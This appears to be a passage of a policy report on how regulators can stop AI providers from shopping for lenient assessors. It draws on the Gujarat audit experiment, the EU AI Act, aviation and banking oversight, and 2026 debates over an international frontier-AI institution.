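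Better auditors do not seem to explain the change. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories the researchers assigned to them than at factories that hired them.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The change in air pollution and the rise of about three percentage points in the share of readings within the limits were both too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate is partly due to a few extreme readings at factories under the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

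The dirtiest factories probably responded most because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Honest reports might have had little effect under a regulator that punished no one.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. If firms still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements, and a higher fee without checks leaves room for bribes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

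An audit under the new system cost nearly twice the old price, not counting the repeat checks, but much of the extra money paid for measurements that auditors had been skipping.

The method would need some changes for AI. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar pollution readings, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a provider's training data is good enough. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore work best for the parts of an assessment that someone else can repeat, such as running the same tests on the same version of a system. Those parts may even be easier to check than a factory's emissions, which can change between visits.

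For ordinary applicants, the AI Act has no equivalent of any of the four changes, and the 2026 amendment did not add one. The Act's closest provisions are the powers it gives the Commission.

### One office for some systems

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the regulation the European Union passed in July 2026, this authority also applies when one company builds the model and another in the same group builds the system, so a developer can't avoid the Office by using a sister company. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

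There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. Outside the largest platforms and search engines, national authorities remain responsible for these and for systems that one company builds on another's model. For example, a small firm that sells hiring software based on a large developer's model still answers to a national authority.

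If a system under the Office needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which has a notified body do the work on its behalf and can end the arrangement at once if the work is poor. As in Gujarat, the provider can't choose its assessor, but it still pays the assessor directly and nobody has to repeat the tests. The regulation also doesn't specify how the Commission should pick the assessor. Few systems will go through this procedure, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems need a notified body.

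The Office has broader enforcement powers. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and order access to its AI systems. The Office can fine companies and, to force them to cooperate, add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

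The Commission already had sole authority over general-purpose models themselves before the amendment. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and test a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. It can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These models don't need approval before release, so developers have no reason to look for a lenient assessor.

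Under central enforcement, companies can't choose a more lenient authority, but no stricter authority can compensate if the Office is weak. The Office's strength will depend partly on its budget. The amendment requires adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

### Making assessors pay for harm

An assessor might be more careful if it had to compensate the people its mistakes hurt. The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless their state takes on the liability or does the assessments itself. It does not give injured people a claim against the assessor. After the *Schmitt* judgment on breast implants, whether they have one depends largely on national law.

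Liability can affect assessors' behaviour before anyone sues. In answers to questions about medical device assessors, the European Commission points out that the EU's top court often refers to official guidance, so assessors reduce their legal risk by following it. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how assessors respond.

Liability deters a lenient assessor only if the damages it expects to pay exceed its profit from lenient certification. In the earlier example, about 55% of the lenient authority's certificates were for unsafe systems. Suppose that a private assessor with the same record makes a profit of €20,000 on each certificate before damages, and that each unsafe system causes €1 million of harm. If victims recover the full amount from the assessor in one case in a hundred, it pays about €5,500 in damages per certificate on average, and leniency is still profitable.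 If they succeed in one case in ten, it pays about €55,000, which is more than its profit. Insurance weakens this deterrent unless insurers charge careless assessors more.

Victims are more likely to sue successfully after a physical injury, because they know that something went wrong. If a face recognition system wrongly turns someone away, that person may never find out which company certified it. Differences between national laws could also encourage assessors to set up where victims find it hardest to sue.

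### How the safeguards compare

The table applies the safeguards to the example of 27 assessors, of which 26 wrongly approve 2% of unsafe systems and one approves 40%. It shows the percentage of unsafe systems left on the market if their makers look for the easiest route. As before, it assumes the assessors' errors are independent.

| Safeguard | Maker gets one application | Maker can keep applying | In the AI Act? |
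|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the maker chooses | 40% | 65% | Choice is the normal rule for biometric systems |
| The lenient assessor loses its designation | 2% | 41% | Yes |
| Random assignment | 3.4% | 65% | No |
| Random assignment, fixed pay and repeat checks | 2.2% | 46% | No |
| One central office, as strict as the 26 | 2% | 2% | Partly, through the AI Office |
| The maker chooses, but host states look for bad systems | 11% | 17% | Yes |
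| Random assignment, and host states look for bad systems | 0.9% | 17% | Only the host states' powers |

The fourth row assumes that the Gujarat changes would cut the lenient assessor's wrong approvals by 80%, from 40% to 8%, and leave the strict assessors' rates unchanged. The 80% figure is a guess, because the lenient assessor may lack skill as well as independence. The central office gives the same answer if a maker applies again. In the last two rows, each of the 26 other states has a 5% chance of finding an unsafe system, and one finding removes it everywhere.

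The table leaves out liability because there is too little evidence to quantify its effect. If the only safeguard is a ban on parallel applications, the column for unlimited applications still applies, because makers can go to one assessor after another. Telling assessors about earlier refusals moves the result towards the other column, but only if later assessors respect the first refusal.

Among the single safeguards, a strict central office and the removal of the lenient assessor work best, each letting 2% of unsafe systems pass. Both are demanding, because the office has to be strict and someone has to identify the lenient assessor before it can be removed. Random assignment lets 3.4% pass without anyone knowing which assessor is lenient, provided that a refused maker can't ask for another draw. With five draws, 16% would pass.

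The lowest figure, 0.9%, comes from combining random assignment, a single application and checks by host states. The checks work because an unsafe system needs only one approval to enter the market but must then get past 26 authorities, which together have a 74% chance of catching it. If each authority had only a 1% chance of catching it, 31% of unsafe systems would remain on the market when makers choose their own assessor, instead of 11%. The table does not count any harm people suffer before anyone removes a system.

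For biometric systems, the AI Act combines free choice of assessor, shared information about refusals and host states' right to intervene. In this example, that combination puts the Act between 40% and 65% before sale, so the outcome depends heavily on how many systems the host states examine.

### Shortages, delays and local favourites

A limit of one application would make a wrong refusal final. In the earlier example, strict authorities refused 20% of safe systems and the lenient one refused 5%. Random assignment with one application would therefore keep about 19% of safe systems off the market. One appeal to a second randomly chosen assessor would cut that to about 4%, but the share of unsafe systems that pass would rise from 3.4% to 6.7%. That seems a good tradeoff for most products. The Act already requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not describe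 how it should work.

A shortage of assessors may be a bigger obstacle. Random assignment needs several assessors who can do the same job, and Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms. If only two notified bodies cover emotion recognition, a provider still has an even chance of getting the weaker one. Assignment would help even then, because an assessor would no longer lose business by refusing to certify a system.

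Shortages also make governments reluctant to supervise assessors. Six years after the EU adopted its medical device regulation, its group of national device regulators, the MDCG, reported good results from measures to increase assessors' capacity. One measure was to postpone the reassessment of the assessors themselves. This probably freed staff to handle applications, but it also delayed the checks that would expose a weak assessor.

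Better pay could ease the shortage of assessors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the fees covered the cost of the work. But providers would have to pay more for each assessment, which would burden small companies most.

Random assignment doesn't have to cause much delay if assessors receive work in proportion to their capacity, as they did in Gujarat. Challenges by host states are slower because a disputed ban can take six months to settle. Meanwhile, the system stays on sale in the other countries unless their own authorities act.

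Governments could also use these powers to protect local companies. This is plausible because patent offices generally favoured local applicants. A state that bans a system under the Act must give its evidence, describe the breach and report the company's reply, and the Commission can overrule it. But the ban applies in that state until the Commission decides, and a start-up that loses a large market for six months may not recover.

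Free choice of assessor protects companies against bias in their home country, because a firm that expects unfair treatment there can apply elsewhere. Random assignment from an EU-wide list would keep much of that protection, since most applicants would get an assessor from another country, but random assignment from a national list would remove it.

### Systems that providers check themselves

Most listed high-risk uses, such as exam scoring and hiring, have no outside assessor, so rules about refusals, designations and assignment do not apply to them. Liability insurance for assessors does not help either.

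The last safeguard is that public authorities check systems after they go on sale. If the provider's own check misses every unsafe system and each of 26 authorities has a 5% chance of finding one, 26% of unsafe systems stay on the market. If the chance is 1%, 77% do. Careful providers will catch many faults themselves, so these figures describe the worst case. But unfair hiring decisions are hard to see from outside, so the lower chance of detection may be more realistic.

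Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about such a system, and a person who receives a harmful decision based on most kinds of listed system can ask the organisation using it to explain the AI's role. Both rights are of little use to people who don't know that AI was involved.

The 2026 amendment made it harder to check systems that providers consider not high-risk even though they fall under a listed use. On the shortened registration form, the provider still names the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. So an authority in Portugal, for example, can't tell from the entry whether anyone is selling the system there.

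Authorities could copy the repeat checks from Gujarat without waiting for more notified bodies. They could pick registered systems at random, ask for the documents and data, and run their own tests. Even a small sample would give providers some reason to be honest, if the authorities have enough staff and punish the violations they find. The Act allows fines for providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

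The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, which makes an early extension unlikely. If providers could still choose their assessors, makers of hiring software could then look for the most lenient one. In the example, that would let through 40% to 65% of unsafe systems, still fewer than if only their makers checked them.

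## How could an international scheme for frontier AI deal with a lenient member?

No treaty obliges a country to accept another country's approval of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). Most governments have no approval process for these models, so there is little to recognise yet. But researchers have described how a scheme could work, and aviation and banking already have arrangements in which states assess one another's regulators and restrict business with countries whose regulators fall short.

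### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. Each state would still supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's laws included the agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling that state specialised chips.

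A lenient state would put the foreign sales of all its AI companies at risk. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission mostly has to deal with weak assessors one at a time.

In Trager and colleagues' version, a certified state would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 calculations, companies that train models on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a developer without a licence at home would struggle to train its model in any other certified state.

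The main reason for certifying states rather than developers is secrecy. An international inspector who examined the leading developers directly would learn how they train their models, and some governments would want that knowledge for their own industries. National regulators can keep it within their own countries. States too small to run a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, which would help where leniency comes from a lack of staff.

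Enforcement is the weak point of most international agreements, because punishing a rule-breaker also hurts the punisher and every member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. They also point to export control groups, whose "no undercut" policy, like a ban on repeat applications, stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing seller.

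The proposed scheme is modelled on shipping, aviation and banking. Port inspections have worked fairly well against lenient ship registries, but they mostly assess individual ships. Aviation and banking oversight also assesses whole states, which is closer to what the scheme requires.

### How aviation treats a weak regulator

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results.

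ICAO can't ground airlines, so enforcement falls to the countries where the planes land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. In practice, a downgraded country's airlines can usually keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. Mexico was downgraded from May 2021 to September 2023.

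A downgrade hurts good airlines as well as bad ones, which seems unfair but may be part of why it works. When Mexico was downgraded, even careful Mexican airlines lost the chance to add new routes, so they had a strong reason to press their government for better supervision. Where all certificates count alike, a careful company loses nothing when its home authority is lax, so it has less reason to press for change.

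Audits can also lead to help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries trained its officials on site, and the state resolved the safety concern. Such training suits a regulator that lacks expertise, but it does little about one that finds leniency profitable, for which the threat of losing routes matters more.

### When a trusted regulator missed a fault

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and foreign authorities relied largely on the FAA's work when they admitted the plane. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

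The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

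A scheme that certifies states would probably have passed the United States throughout. The FAA had the laws, staff and procedures that an auditor looks for, and it downgraded other states itself. Its fault was in how it handled one system on one aircraft, a level of detail that an audit of a whole regulator would rarely reach.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the US regulator, the FAA, did so a day after that. The European regulator then declined to rely on the FAA's clearance of the redesigned plane. It ran its own review and test flights, and let the MAX return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did.

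This is a reason for host regulators to repeat the checks on whatever is new and dangerous in a product, even when they trust the home regulator, though they need not repeat every test. For a frontier model, they might concentrate on whether it can help with cyberattacks, or how it behaves when it works for days without supervision.

### Blacklists in banking

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards, evaluates countries against them, and publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their faults under closer monitoring. The FATF calls on other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to those on the black list.

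The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors take it into account. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that a listed country received up to 10% fewer international payments, while the number it sent did not change. Both figures are uncertain, since a country with poor bank supervision often has other problems that would put investors off. But governments do care about being listed, and Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa have all carried out reforms in recent years to get off the list.

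It is less clear that such reforms stop much money laundering. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years before, but that many were still poor at using them.

For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international rules requiring them to establish who the client is. They emailed more than 3,700 of these firms, posing as customers, some of them obviously suspicious. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens asked for it more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

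One likely explanation is that the havens had spent years under threat of listing and the rich countries had not. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on finding out who owns a company, yet did not put the country on the grey list. This was defensible because listing depends on how many ratings are poor, and most of the American ones were better. But people could still set up anonymous companies in the world's largest economy.

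Since 2013 the FATF has also rated countries on results, under 11 headings, and Trager and colleagues expect the AI organisation to do something similar. One simple way would be to repeat a sample of the regulator's tests. In the earlier example, the lenient authority issued 73 certificates, 40 of them for unsafe systems. An auditor who properly tested five of the 73 at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one unsafe system, whereas an inspection of the authority's manuals might find nothing wrong.

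This works less well for frontier AI, because a state may license only two or three models a year. With too few to sample, auditors would have to examine the models themselves, which brings back the secrecy problem that certifying states was supposed to avoid. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear inspection, where the international agency lets only a few staff see secret intelligence and punishes leaks. They still expect leading states to withhold some information.

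### What the safety institutes share

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, the participants promised to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate".

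This promise doesn't oblige any institute to accept another's evaluation in place of its own, and no published agreement seems to. In most countries such an agreement would have little legal effect, because the institute can't approve or ban a model. In their first joint testing exercise, on a model from Meta, members found that small differences in method could change the results, so they would need common methods before one could safely rely on another's figures.

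Thurnherr recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and testing software by default. They should decide case by case whether to share test results for models already on the market, and should not by default give the network results for unreleased models. A leak could help competitors, and companies might stop giving the institutes access, which is often voluntary. The advice is sensible for the two governments, but other countries would learn of a problem only after their own people could use the model.

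Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which every institute uses the same methods and misses the same flaws.

Most countries are not yet ready to rely on each other's checks or to pass a demanding certification. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for controlling how companies deploy models. Public information may miss what governments do in private, but an international body that required these capabilities now would have few members, and if it dropped the requirement, it would certify states that can't check much.

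### The 2026 call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for stronger international oversight. Leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission.

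The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The text invites discussion of an institution that nobody has yet created. It also includes no consequences for a state that supervises its developers badly, and no provision for certification, blacklists or trade bans. Like ICAO without the FAA, such an institution might discover a lenient state, but other governments would have to decide whether to act. This vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures.

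The United States had already stated its opposition in June, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework and urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the White House said it would press the G20 countries not to set up new bodies to govern AI. The G20 can't force governments to act, but they cite its language when they act at home, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

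The day after the appeal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Later that day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

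China did not support the appeal either, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), but *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that it does not oppose international oversight within the UN. That position commits China to little while the United States refuses to take part, and it doesn't show that China would let foreign inspectors examine its own developers.

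The American objection has some substance. Countries without leading developers would gain a say over an industry they don't have, and some might use the monitoring to learn its secrets, a danger that Trager and colleagues also take seriously. Washington is also not lenient in every respect. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its strongest models. But it intends to make such decisions alone, which leaves other countries dependent on its judgment.

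Efforts since then have been voluntary. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms to shut down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two days later Britain, which is not on the Finnish list of signatories, agreed with Norway to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

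### A lenient member too powerful to exclude

The proposal to certify states relies on excluding those that don't meet the standard. The United States and China lead in AI, so if either stayed outside, or joined and then supervised its developers badly, the other members would have to give up many of the best AI products to enforce their own rules.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakens or collapses the agreement. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 countries form the scheme without the United States. Each buys 30% of its AI products from American companies and 60% from the other 19 members in equal shares, and makes the remaining 10% itself. Members must ban products from every uncertified country, including any member that leaves. The table shows the share of its AI products that a remaining member would lose.

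| Members that have already left | Loss if this member stays | Loss if it leaves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 54% |
| 4 | 43% | 47% |
| 5 | 46% | 44% |

At first every member does better by staying. But each departure adds to what the others must ban and reduces what they would lose by leaving, and after the fifth, all the remaining members have reason to leave. If American companies supplied 50% and fellow members 40%, the scheme would not start. Europe is probably closer to this second case, because American firms hold about 70% of its cloud market. The example leaves out the members' own sales abroad and the value of greater safety, which might persuade some members to accept the loss.

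One response is to give powerful states more influence so that they join. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think an AI organisation could do the same. But the states whose developers most need checking would then help set the minimum standard. Trager and colleagues also note that the major powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but have diverging interests in AI regulation.

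A milder penalty than banning a lenient state's products would be easier to keep up. Members could copy the FAA, letting models already on sale stay and making only new ones wait. This would put members at little disadvantage at first. The pressure on the lenient state would grow with each new generation of models, but so would the disadvantage to members whose competitors were using them.

Hosts could also judge companies directly when they can't rely on the home state. Trager and colleagues mention making market access depend on monitoring of individual firms by the organisation or a leading state. They warn that home governments would resent this and that it could make state certification less valuable. But it has a major advantage when the lenient state is powerful, because a careful American developer could keep its foreign customers by submitting to foreign checks even if Washington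 opposed the scheme.

Some developers might accept foreign inspections. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due to address the UN Security Council on AI the day after Trump's speech, and Amodei had asked for independent evaluators to get complete access to the leading companies, as Roytburg reports. But their government could forbid them to show a model to foreign inspectors on the same national security grounds it used in June.

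Company checks also depend on being able to keep a product out. Physical goods can be stopped at a port, but the possible equivalents for AI all have gaps, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.
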